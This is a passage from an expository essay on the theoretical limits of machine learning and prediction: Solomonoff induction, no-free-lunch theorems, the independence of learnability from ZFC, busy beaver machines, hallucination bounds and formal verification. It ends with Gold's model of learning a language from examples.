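$$\text{cost of the average}\;\le\;\text{cost of that predictor}+\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

Suppose a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024 gets the sequence exactly right. The average's total loss is then at most 10 bits. Its loss is at least 1 bit each time it gives the actual next item a probability of one half or less, so this happens at most ten times, however long the sequence is.

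Some programs on the list never finish calculating a probability, and no program can filter them all out. If one could, the weighted average would be computable and Putnam's proof would apply to it.

Leonid Levin made another of Solomonoff's proposals rigorous in the early 1970s. His version keeps the programs that may stop producing output, and a program can list all of these. But the probabilities that a sequence continues with a 0 or with a 1 may then add up to less than 1, because some programs produce nothing further. We also can't calculate the values exactly, only find better and better lower bounds without knowing how far they are from the exact values.

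At first this seems to defeat Putnam's argument, because the weighted average now belongs to the same class as the programs it averages. But if M(x) is the value for the sequence x, the predicted chance of a 1 is the ratio

$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

and lower bounds on the top and the bottom don't give a lower bound on the ratio. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate these predictions from below. If one could, we would feed the predictor 1s until the lower bound showed that it gave another 1 a chance above one half. Then we would feed it a 0, go back to 1s until the same thing happened, and so on. A program could generate this sequence, and the predictor would go on being surprised by the 0s forever. That is impossible, because the predictor is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

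Anyone who wants a prediction from Solomonoff's method therefore has to stop approximating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no program can decide, the method isn't really usable. Sterkenburg thinks this shows that no universal method of prediction exists, rather than that Solomonoff found the best compromise between Putnam's conditions. Even the uncomputable version covers only worlds that a program could generate. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature isn't subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

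Solomonoff regarded his method as a gold standard that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this standard rules out no practical method. The predictor has infinitely many versions, depending on the choice of universal programming language, and for any practical method we can pick a language and a computing limit that make it count as an approximation. He recommends studying the assumptions a learning method makes, because every usable method makes some.

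### Averaging over every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar conclusion, proved by counting. In an example adapted from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. We have tasted five and want to predict which of the other three are tasty.

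There are eight ways to label the three untasted kinds. Whatever a method predicts, it makes no errors on one of them, one error on three of them, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. So over all eight ways, it averages

$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot 1+3\cdot 2+1\cdot 3}{8}=1.5$$

errors. If none of the first five bowls was tasty, a method that expects the rest to be bad does no better on average than one that expects them all to be delicious.

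David Wolpert, who proved general versions of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation is the standard practice of setting aside part of the data and choosing the algorithm that predicts it best. In Wolpert's view, this is no more justified than choosing the algorithm that predicts it worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also applies the result to scientists, since a scientist who chooses among algorithms by a fixed rule is in effect another algorithm.

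The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on giving all eight labellings equal weight. This assumes, in effect, that a separate coin toss decides whether each untasted kind is good, so we can learn nothing about the other three kinds from the first five bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this assumption lacks motivation and can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. If we give half the weight to "none of the three is tasty" and spread the other half over all eight labellings, the method that predicts bad oatmeal averages 0.75 errors and the opposite method averages 2.25.

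Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data are far from random. Nearly all possible data sets lack any pattern that would allow a short description. For example, at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by 20 or more bits. But when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels in real image and tabular data sets, they saved a great deal of space, even after counting the size of the network.

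They also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. Networks built for images could learn from tables of data, such as airline delay records, that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. Language models gave simple number sequences higher probability even before training, when their weights were random.

These experiments are good evidence that learning methods don't all perform equally well in our world. They can't prove that the next data set will also have a simple pattern, which is the problem of induction. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the data. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor favours what is simple in some language, so a preference for simplicity doesn't make a network universal. Networks may just have a particular bias that suits much of the data people have collected.

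In another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, every learner has some task on which it does badly and another learner succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this version for methods that take only data, but reply that many standard algorithms also take a hypothesis class and are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best member of that class. On this understanding, theory can show that cross-validation is better than its opposite. The guarantee doesn't help if the class lacks the right pattern, as the X-ray program's list lacked the new virus.

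### Which classes a method can learn

Much of learning theory is therefore about which hypothesis classes a method can learn. In the standard definition, a class is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will probably find a hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best in the class. The number of examples may depend on how much accuracy and certainty we want, but the same number must be enough for every possible source of data.

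For yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of intervals on a line gives "yes" to points inside an interval and "no" to points outside it. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but they can't give "yes" to the outer two of three points and "no" to the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The class of all labellings of an infinite set has infinite VC dimension, so no method can learn it.

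Researchers hoped to find a number like this for other learning problems. In *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) showed that no number of the usual kind exists for one general type of problem. In one case, ZFC doesn't settle whether the problem is learnable.

They call this type of problem EMX, for "estimating the maximum". Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, explains their example of a website owner who has to choose an advertisement. The owner knows which people each advertisement appeals to, but not how likely each person is to visit. After seeing a sample of visitors, the owner wants to choose an advertisement that appeals to nearly as large a share of future visitors as possible.

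In the case ZFC leaves open, the possible visitors are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and there is an advertisement for every finite set of them. The probability is concentrated on a countable set of visitors, meaning one whose members we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. After a fixed number of draws, the learner has to name a finite set that contains at least two thirds of the probability, and succeed at least two thirds of the time. The learner has to include visitors it has never seen, because a sample of 100 may come from a million equally likely visitors.

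If the visitors' names were whole numbers, this would be easy, because the learner could list every number up to the largest in the sample. This fails only if the numbers above the largest one hold more than a third of the probability. The chance that three draws all miss a group that probable is at most 30%, so three draws are enough. Taylor compares this strategy to estimating how many tanks Germany had built in the Second World War from the highest serial number on a captured tank.

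### Alice, Bob and the size of the continuum

Ben-David and colleagues connected the problem to a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who has to name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. With whole numbers, she sends only the largest, and Bob names every whole number up to it. This strategy doesn't work for real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them below any positive number.

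Whether a limited message is always enough depends on how many points there are. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size, and ℵ₂ is the one after that. In a set of size ℵ₁, we can put the points in an order in which only countably many come before any given point. Alice sends the last of her points in this order. The points before it can be arranged in a list, and she also sends whichever of her remaining points is furthest along that list. Bob names these two points and everything on the list up to the second. So two points are enough for size ℵ₁, three for ℵ₂, and so on.

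A strategy for this game gives us a learner. Suppose Alice never sends more than k points. From a sample of m points, the learner considers every message of up to k points that Alice could have sent, and names everything that Bob would name in reply. To see how much it misses, imagine m + 1 draws and hide one at random. Alice's message for the full set has at most k points. If the hidden point isn't one of them, the learner could have formed the same message from the visible points, so its answer includes the hidden point. On average, the learner therefore misses at most

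$$\frac{k}{m+1}$$

of the probability. Ben-David and colleagues also prove the converse, that any successful learner gives Alice and Bob a strategy.

The problem is therefore learnable if and only if the set of real numbers has one of the sizes ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. Under the continuum hypothesis, the size is ℵ₁, so two points are enough for Alice and 17 draws are enough for the learner. But ZFC also allows the set of real numbers to be larger than all these sizes, in which case no number of draws is enough. The continuum hypothesis is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, since the problem is also learnable if the size is ℵ₂.

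This is also why no number like the VC dimension determines which EMX problems are learnable. We can confirm that a VC dimension is at least 2 by finding two points and four members of the class that label them in all four possible ways. Any number we could check this way would be the same whatever the size of the continuum, but learnability can change with it.

In a 2018 University of Waterloo news item that begins with Gödel's work of 1931, Ben-David describes the result as the first demonstration of a concrete problem in statistical machine learning that cannot be answered, but the paper itself says that this case may not arise in practice. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, complains that a news story in Nature confused Gödel's incompleteness theorems with the independence of the continuum hypothesis. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that independence by other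 means, showing that ZFC is compatible with both the hypothesis and its negation.

Hart also argues that the problem isn't really open, because no algorithm can solve it. The axiom of choice guarantees that the orderings Alice and Bob rely on exist, but it gives no way to calculate them. Suppose instead that Alice has to compress her points by leaving one out, and that her message changes only gradually as the points move. She can't switch from leaving out the largest point to leaving out the smallest, so she must always leave out the point in the same position in the order. If that is the largest, Bob knows only that the missing number is above the others, which leaves infinitely many possibilities.

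Hart extends this to all Borel measurable functions, a very broad family that includes any rule a computer could follow. ZFC proves that none of these functions is a successful learner, so he suggests the published paper should have been titled "EMX-learning is impossible". He also thinks the real numbers are a distraction. If the points are fractions instead, they are countable and Alice needs to send only one of them, though Hart leaves open whether the resulting learner would be useful.

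### A class of VC dimension two

Other researchers have used EMX to show that ZFC doesn't settle whether certain other problems are learnable, including some in which a learner chooses actions and sees only the rewards of those it chose. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) found a new example with a different method in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. They study learning from positive examples alone, as when medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely certify that a patient doesn't have it. The learner's answer must belong to the hypothesis class, and labeling a negative case "yes" also counts as an error.

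Their class uses a very large infinite set A and a countable list of extra points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which they call markers. It contains every set with just one point, and also the sets

$$h_j=A\cup\{b_j\},$$

each of which adds one marker to A. The VC dimension is 2. For a point a in A and the marker b₁, the set h₁ contains both, two of the one-point sets contain one each, and any other one-point set contains neither.

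If the learner sees several different points of A, the correct answer must be one of the sets hⱼ, but the sample may not show which. A one-point answer would miss almost everything. If the learner chooses the wrong hⱼ, it wrongly includes a marker that may make up half of all cases. A learner that can use random numbers can easily limit this risk by choosing at random from the first 100 markers, so that it includes any particular wrong marker at most 1% of the time.

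A learner without random numbers has to get its variety from the sample, which works if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. The learner assigns each point of A its own real number, finds a fraction that splits the sample into two reasonably large groups, and uses that fraction and the number of sample points below it to choose j. That number varies from sample to sample, so no single j comes up too often.

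If A is large enough, every such rule fails. A theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees that, for any rule and any sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the rule either always returns a one-point set or always returns hⱼ with the same j. (The AI model GPT-6-Pro suggested using this theorem here.) If it always returns hⱼ, we can draw the samples from that subset, make hⱼ₊₁ the correct answer, and give the marker bⱼ half the probability. The learner is then wrong about at least half the cases in at least three samples out of four.

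The Erdős–Rado argument requires A to be larger than the set of real numbers, larger than the set of all sets of real numbers, and so on. Ben-David and colleagues give A the smallest size above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. ZFC is compatible with this A being large enough for the argument, and also with it being smaller than the set of real numbers. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor disproves that a learner without random numbers exists.

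It does prove that a learner that uses random numbers exists, and neural network training usually uses them. For countable sets of possible inputs, Ben-David and colleagues give conditions, provable in ZFC, for when a learner that doesn't use random numbers exists. The inputs to a digital computer form such a set, because each is a finite string of bits and there are only countably many of those.

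### Requiring the learner to be a program

The learners in these results can be any functions, including ones no computer could carry out. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that requiring learners to be programs would rule out results like the one about EMX, because each learner would then have a finite description. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) shows that independence still arises in another form under this requirement. Requiring learners to be programs also creates new limits on them.

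One of the examples he discusses has a hypothesis for each program. The hypothesis for program number i labels the number 2i "yes", and also 2i + 1 if the program halts when given its own number. A learner that is given a "yes" for 2i and has to return one of these hypotheses must work out whether the program halts, which no program can do in general. The difficulty disappears if the learner may return any set of one or two numbers.

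Sterkenburg proves that for another class, even this freedom doesn't help. The inputs are now programs, and there is a hypothesis for each number of steps s, which says "yes" to the programs that halt on their own number within s steps. The VC dimension is only 1, because if one program halts before another, no hypothesis says "yes" to the second alone. So some function learns the class, but no program does. The proof has three steps:

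1. For any computable learner and any large enough group of inputs, a program can find a labelling on which the learner does badly. This is a no-free-lunch theorem in computable form. If the learner can learn the class, this labelling can't belong to it.
2. A successful learner would therefore give us a program B that takes a group of programs and names a pattern of halting and not halting that no hypothesis matches.
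3. We can write a group of programs that each obtain the text of the whole group, run B on it, and halt or loop forever according to the pattern that B names. After enough steps, a hypothesis does match the pattern, which is a contradiction.

As for independence, Sterkenburg describes a 2021 construction by Matthias Caro that gives, for any suitable formal system F, a class whose VC dimension is finite if and only if F is consistent. We can illustrate the idea with a program that lists intervals with whole-number endpoints while searching F's proofs for a contradiction. If it finds one, it starts adding every finite set of whole numbers to the class. If F is consistent, the class contains only intervals, and a simple program can learn it. Otherwise, the VC dimension is infinite and nothing can learn the class.

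This reasoning can be formalized in F, so if F could prove that the class is learnable, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent system. If F is sound, it can't prove that the class is not learnable either. So Gödel's theorem applies here to a question about machine learning, and the learner is an ordinary program.

Sterkenburg also gives a more general argument, based on Rice's theorem. Each program that lists hypotheses from a fixed collection defines a class. If some of these classes are learnable and others are not, no program can correctly decide, for every such listing program, whether its class is learnable. It follows that there are infinitely many classes whose learnability ZFC can neither prove nor disprove, provided that ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic.

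Agarwal and colleagues were right that requiring learners to be programs changes the kind of independence. Whether a class is learnable is then equivalent to a statement of arithmetic, and the size of the continuum no longer matters. According to Sterkenburg, most experts on the foundations of mathematics would say that such statements are true or false even if the axioms don't settle them. They disagree much more about the continuum hypothesis. But independence is still possible for things with a finite description. The contrary program C has a short text, and F still can't prove that it never halts.

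Suppose we build the interval class with ZFC as the formal system. If ZFC is consistent, a program can learn the class by choosing the interval that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. ZFC can't prove that the program will succeed, but this doesn't cause the program to make more errors. For the class based on halting times, every program fails on some source of data, and stronger axioms wouldn't change that.

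## Whether the unreachable cases turn up in practice

Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and programmers have written a great deal of working software since. The limits on learned models may likewise matter little in practice, if the cases in which a model has to fail are rare enough. Whether they matter depends on how often such cases occur and how much harm the failures do, and the impossibility proofs don't establish either.

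### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues defend a version of this view in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the theorem of Xu and colleagues by applying its construction to a list of all computable models. This gives a single truth that every model gets wrong from some question onwards. This truth isn't computable, so we can no longer reply that some other program gets it right.

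Even so, an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose half of all inputs are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on, so that length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A model that is wrong on every input longer than 20 characters makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is

$$\sum_{n=21}^{\infty}2^{-n}=2^{-20}\approx 0.00000095,$$

or about one in a million.

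In their main theorem, Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as we like, whatever the correct answers are and however often each input occurs. The method in their proof is rote memorisation, which stores every training input with its answer in a table and returns a blank for anything else. As the data grow, the table covers nearly everything people are likely to ask, and the remaining error is at most the missing mass. The program would make a poor chatbot, and they don't recommend it.

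They conclude that if hallucinations are frequent enough to cause trouble, we should attribute them to the data or the algorithm, including a lack of computing time, rather than to the diagonal argument. That seems right, because the proof would also hold for a model that errs once in a trillion questions, so it can't explain why a particular model errs once in ten.

### What the theorem asks of the data

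The theorem has three conditions:

- The training inputs come from the same source as the questions people will ask, and are drawn independently.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough examples.

Suzuki and colleagues call the second condition a strong assumption, though they say it would essentially be enough if the most common answer to each question were right. The condition is hardest to meet for the questions that the impossibility proofs are about. A rote learner can store the answers to halting questions, but someone has to work them out first, and no program can do that in every case.

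The third condition is much worse. In the example above, suppose the only characters are 0 and 1 and all strings of the same length are equally likely. A rote learner then needs about 1.6 trillion examples to reduce its error rate to one in a million, and halving that rate takes four times as many. This case is easy because half the inputs are a single character. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁷¹ strings of 50 characters, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

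Hardly any of those strings are sensible questions, but the theorem makes no assumptions about language, so this doesn't affect its result. The researchers also prove that a cleverer method wouldn't help much under the same conditions. If there are too few examples, any method will be wrong at least half the time on average for some truth and some source of questions. Unless we know something in advance about how long the inputs tend to be, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source.

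Real language models need far less data because language and the world have patterns. Suzuki and colleagues say that theorists will need assumptions about these patterns to explain why the models succeed. Their own theorem therefore gives little reason for optimism, although it does remove a reason for pessimism. We still have to test a model to find out how often it errs.

They also ask whether a tiny probability of error is good enough, and give data compression as an example. Suppose we record 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Almost every sequence we see will have roughly 100 heads, so we can give short codes to those sequences and none to the rest. This takes little more than 470 bits instead of 1,000. The code fails on the vast majority of possible sequences, but engineers accept this because those sequences almost never occur. The researchers acknowledge that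 such errors may matter more in other uses.

### Almost all programs, in one kind of machine

Whether the limits matter also depends on what share of programs are hard to predict. The usual model for studying this is the Turing machine, which has a finite number of states and a head that moves along a tape of cells. A table specifies, for each state and each symbol on the tape, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next or whether to halt.

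Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a fast program can settle the halting problem for almost all of these machines, in the sense that the share of n-state machines it settles approaches 100% as n grows. In their model, the tape has a left edge, where the head starts, and a machine stops working if its head moves past that edge.

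The proof depends on that edge. While a machine with a randomly chosen table keeps entering new states, it reads table entries it hasn't used before, so each move is equally likely to be left or right. Half of all machines go left on their first step and fall off at once. Another eighth go right, left and left, and fall off on the third step. A head that moves at random will eventually fall off, and a machine with many states usually takes a long time to repeat one. With a million states, about 97% of machines fall off before repeating a state. The fast program runs the machine until it halts, falls off or repeats a state, and gives no answer in the last case.

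Almost all of these machines crash because the head falls off the end of the tape before they do anything interesting. The proof doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head then can't fall off.

The opposite result holds in some programming languages. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if a program can correctly decide membership for a share of cases that approaches 100%, and can tell which cases those are. In a language where the computer ignores everything after an end marker, every longer string that starts with a 100-bit program P, including its end marker, behaves exactly like P. Only one in 2¹⁰⁰ strings starts with P, but that share stays the same as the strings get longer.

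If halting were almost decidable in this language, the program that settles almost all cases would have to settle at least one of these strings. We could try adding different endings to P, one at a time, until that program gave an answer, which would also be correct for P. This would solve the halting problem for every P, which is impossible.

The meaning of "almost all programs" therefore depends on how we write programs down, and we can't infer much from either result about the programs people use. Programmers usually write code so that they can see why it stops, rather than choosing it at random.

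### Small machines that ZFC cannot settle

We can also look for the smallest program whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics leave open. The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, provides a scale. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, players pick a number of rules, n, and look for the machine with n rules that runs longest before halting. The number of steps it takes is BB(n). (Each "rule" here is what we have called a state, with its entries in the table.)

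If we know BB(n), we can settle the halting problem for every n-state machine that starts on a blank tape, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. So if some n-state machine halts only when it finds a contradiction in ZFC, and ZFC is sound, then ZFC can't prove the value of BB(n). If it could, it could also prove that the machine runs for more than BB(n) steps and so never halts, which would prove ZFC's own consistency.

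According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 215 states in late October 2026. It searches all possible proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. (The wiki works with ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but both theories can settle whether a machine halts for exactly the same machines.) Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first such machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. The record stood at 432 from August 2025 until October 2026, when four new machines appeared in eleven days. ChatGPT or Claude helped with three of them.

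The table for a machine with 215 states fits into about half a kilobyte, so even a very short program can be one whose halting is undecidable in ZFC. The minimum number of states needed may be much lower. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 are enough for ZFC and 10 for Peano arithmetic. The minimum for ZFC is at least six, because mathematicians have settled every machine with up to five states in a computer-checked proof.

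BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research summary, listed 1,314 six-state machines in January 2026 that nobody had shown to halt or run forever, and the number fell again in February. Some of these cases may be independent of ZFC, though nobody has shown that any are. Running the machines until they halt isn't practical either. A computer can run 47,176,870 steps, the value of BB(5), in a moment, but BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

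Every machine whose behavior is known to be undecidable in ZFC was built to have that property. This is weak evidence that such programs are rare in ordinary work, because one that we came across by accident would look like any other program we had failed to understand.

### Proofs about particular programs

Rice's theorem still allows a proof that one particular program never crashes. A loop that counts down from the length of a file to zero must end, because the counter drops by one each time. We can see this without a method that works for all loops. If we can't find a proof that a loop ends, we can often rewrite the loop so that we can.

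Experts used to need years to produce such proofs for a large piece of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs. This kind of testing covers only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs ends normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

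We could in principle check all this by brute force, since the inputs have a maximum size and a real computer has finite memory, but there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs. The proofs work because programmers gave the code a structure that a proof can follow.

The proofs also have limits that have little to do with Rice's theorem. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover a faulty chip. They would also hold for an image library that turned every photograph into a black square, as long as it never crashed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about AI-written proofs in general. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest, but the point is sound. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions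 to make. A proof doesn't cover possibilities that the description of the system leaves out.

For a chatbot, the main difficulty is stating the property to be proved. Nobody knows how to state "never misleads the user" in a form that a proof checker could use, whereas "never reads outside its own memory" has a precise meaning for a compiled program.

### Open problems that turned out to have answers

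Many mathematical problems can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, we can write a short program that tries all positive whole numbers a, b and c with every whole number n above 2, and halts if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that this program never halts. Fermat wrote down the claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Until then, one could reasonably have wondered whether it was true but unprovable from the axioms.

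Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a version of the proof that a computer has checked in full. Claude wrote it in 11 days, and it includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, have also solved dozens of open problems within a few months, according to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the help of Claude models. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only 78 of these are counterexamples, for which a successful search is often enough. Most of the others are proofs, and a missing axiom is much more likely to block a proof than a counterexample.

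These results show that a problem can stay open for a century or more just because nobody has found the proof. Experts' failure to solve a problem is therefore poor evidence that it is independent.

These successes don't show that independence is rare among the remaining problems, because a statement that someone has proved or refuted can't be independent. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues give no way to tell which of the other 3,600 or so need a better idea and which need a new axiom. The choice of problems also matters, because independence is most common in logic, foundations and set theory. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made by language models, has only 18 problems from those fields and 117 from number theory and related geometry.

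One of the October results is about undecidability. Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the same is true for solutions in fractions. (The equation y² = x³ − 2 has one, since x = 3 and y = 5 works.) The usual plan for proving it was to define the whole numbers within the fractions, using a restricted kind of formula that nobody could find. The model proved it in 62 pages without such a formula. People had been asking this question for its own sake, so undecidable families do turn up without anyone building them to defeat a program, though as before, many of their members are easy to decide.

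### Building systems that can be checked

If we can't check every possible program, we can restrict ourselves to programs that we know how to check. Melo and colleagues (2025) recommend this for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard of good behaviour. But if we start with a finite set of operations proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, every system we build will be safe, and a program can list all such systems. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build safety into a system's architecture instead of adding it to a finished model. They also want every system to be guaranteed to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

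Programmers already use the second idea. In a language where every loop's number of repetitions is set before it starts, all programs halt. But some useful programs that always halt can't be written in the language. One is the program that runs any program of the language on any input. If it could be written, the do-the-opposite trick would produce a contradiction.

Requiring a system to halt achieves less than the paper's title suggests. Given any program P, we can write a new program that reads a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The new program always halts, but it outputs 1 for some n only if P eventually halts, and no program can decide that for every P. If 1 stands for a harmful action, no general method can determine whether each system built this way is harmless, even though they all halt.

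The approach therefore depends on the safe operations, and it is hard to see what they would be for a neural network. Its basic operations are additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, none of which is harmful by itself. Whether the network gives dangerous advice depends on billions of weights, and combining harmless operations doesn't guarantee harmless advice. The approach looks more promising for the software around a model. A small program can check that a payment is below $100 before it goes through, and we can prove that the check works whatever the model outputs.

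### When rare inputs stop being rare

A small probability of error is reassuring only if the inputs keep coming from the same source. The model in the earlier example errs once in a million questions because only one question in a million is longer than 20 characters. An attacker who learns this can send it 21-character questions, and it will be wrong every time. The theorem of Suzuki and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since the attacker chooses the questions after training and needn't imitate the training data. For the same reason, a proof that a library is safe on every input below 64 MB is much more useful to its users than a test showing that it is safe on almost all of them.

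Rare errors can still matter if there are many questions or if a single error is very expensive. A service that answers a billion questions a day with one error in a million gives a thousand wrong answers daily. If a wrong answer costs $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of giving it costs $10 per question on average, which may be more than the answer is worth. But this is a reason to care about rare errors of every kind, and the diagonal proofs give us no reason to think that the expensive errors will be the ones they construct.

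Questions that refer to the model itself are harder to dismiss. Hardly anyone will ask an AI system about the program that Panigrahy and Sharan wrote to defeat it, but milder cases are common. When a navigation app reports an empty road, drivers go there and the road fills up. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may cause one, or may prompt the government to prevent it. In each case the forecast changes the outcome, much as Panigrahy and Sharan's program takes the system's answer as input and then does something else.

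In the milder cases, there is usually some prediction that comes true even after people react to it. Suppose more drivers choose a road when an app predicts a shorter journey, so that a forecast of 20 minutes leads to a journey of 40, and a forecast of 40 leads to one of 20. If the response is gradual, some forecast in between will match the journey that results. There may be no such forecast if the response is abrupt, as when a regulator closes a bank as soon as the predicted risk goes above 50%. AI systems that predict one another's decisions may well face more cases like this, because programs often act on sharp thresholds.

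### Running out of time first

Long before a system meets an undecidable question, it is likely to meet one that it could answer but not in the time it has. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) make this argument about language models in *Hallucination Stations*. To produce one token, a standard model does roughly

$$N^2\cdot d$$

operations, where N is the number of tokens it reads and d is the width of the model, the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. The amount of work is the same whether the question is easy or hard. So if a task needs more operations than that, they argue, the model can't carry it out, and whatever it answers will be a hallucination. Nor can it reliably check another system's answer when checking takes that long.

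They count a task as out of reach if it takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the prompt length N. That threshold is too low for short prompts. If N is at most the model's width d, then n³ is smaller than N²·d, so the model has enough operations for a task of n³ steps. With a width of 3,000, for example, the argument doesn't rule out such a task for prompts of 3,000 tokens or fewer. It may not apply to longer prompts either. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain both tables, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. A model with enough operations may still use them badly, but counting them can't show that it must fail.

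The argument is much stronger for tasks whose cost explodes. Suppose a salesman has to visit 20 cities and return home, and a model proposes a route. It is easy to check that the route visits every city. To check that no other route is shorter, the obvious method compares it with all the others, and there are

$$\frac{19!}{2}\approx 6\times 10^{16}$$

routes. No model can go through that many while producing a one-word answer.

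However, a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and each extra token gives it roughly another N²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka reply that hard tasks require far more tokens than a model may use for reasoning. This is true of the salesman's routes but not of many ordinary calculations.

Tools make a bigger difference. A model with a code interpreter can write ten lines of code to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, and the computer will do the billion multiplications in about a second. The model only has to get the ten lines right. We can therefore infer very little about what the whole system can do from a limit on what the network can do in one pass.

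Even with tools, the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added. A computer that checks a billion routes a second would take about two years to check every route through 20 cities and about ten million years for 25. But other methods can rule out enormous numbers of routes at once. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues used such methods to find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest. These methods would probably fail on some problems of the same size, and the only way to find out whether they work on a particular problem may be to try them.

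If a system runs code that hasn't finished when the time is up, it has a clear reason to answer "I don't know". A model that answers in a single pass gets no such signal, since it does the same amount of computation and produces an equally fluent answer whether or not it was able to do the task.

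## Whether a model can find its own gaps

A language model might learn from examples to recognise its errors and answer "I don't know" instead, even without a warning that a task is beyond it. Whether it can do so depends heavily on the examples. Training text contains what people wrote but mostly doesn't mark which other statements would have been false, and for many families of possible truths, correct examples alone are not enough to learn to recognise errors.

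### Learning from correct examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can identify an unknown language from examples. In his theory, a language is any set of strings. The learner starts with a family of languages that includes the correct one, then receives strings from that language in an arbitrary order, with every string eventually appearing. After each string it guesses a language. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, although it gets no signal when it reaches that point.

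We can treat the strings as statements, and each language as the set of statements that are true in one possible world. To keep the statements simple, let them be integers, and suppose these worlds are possible:

$$W_0=\{0,1,2,\dots\},\quad W_1=\{-1,0,1,\dots\},\quad W_2=\{-2,-1,0,\dots\},\quad\dots$$

There is also one more world, W∞, which contains every integer.

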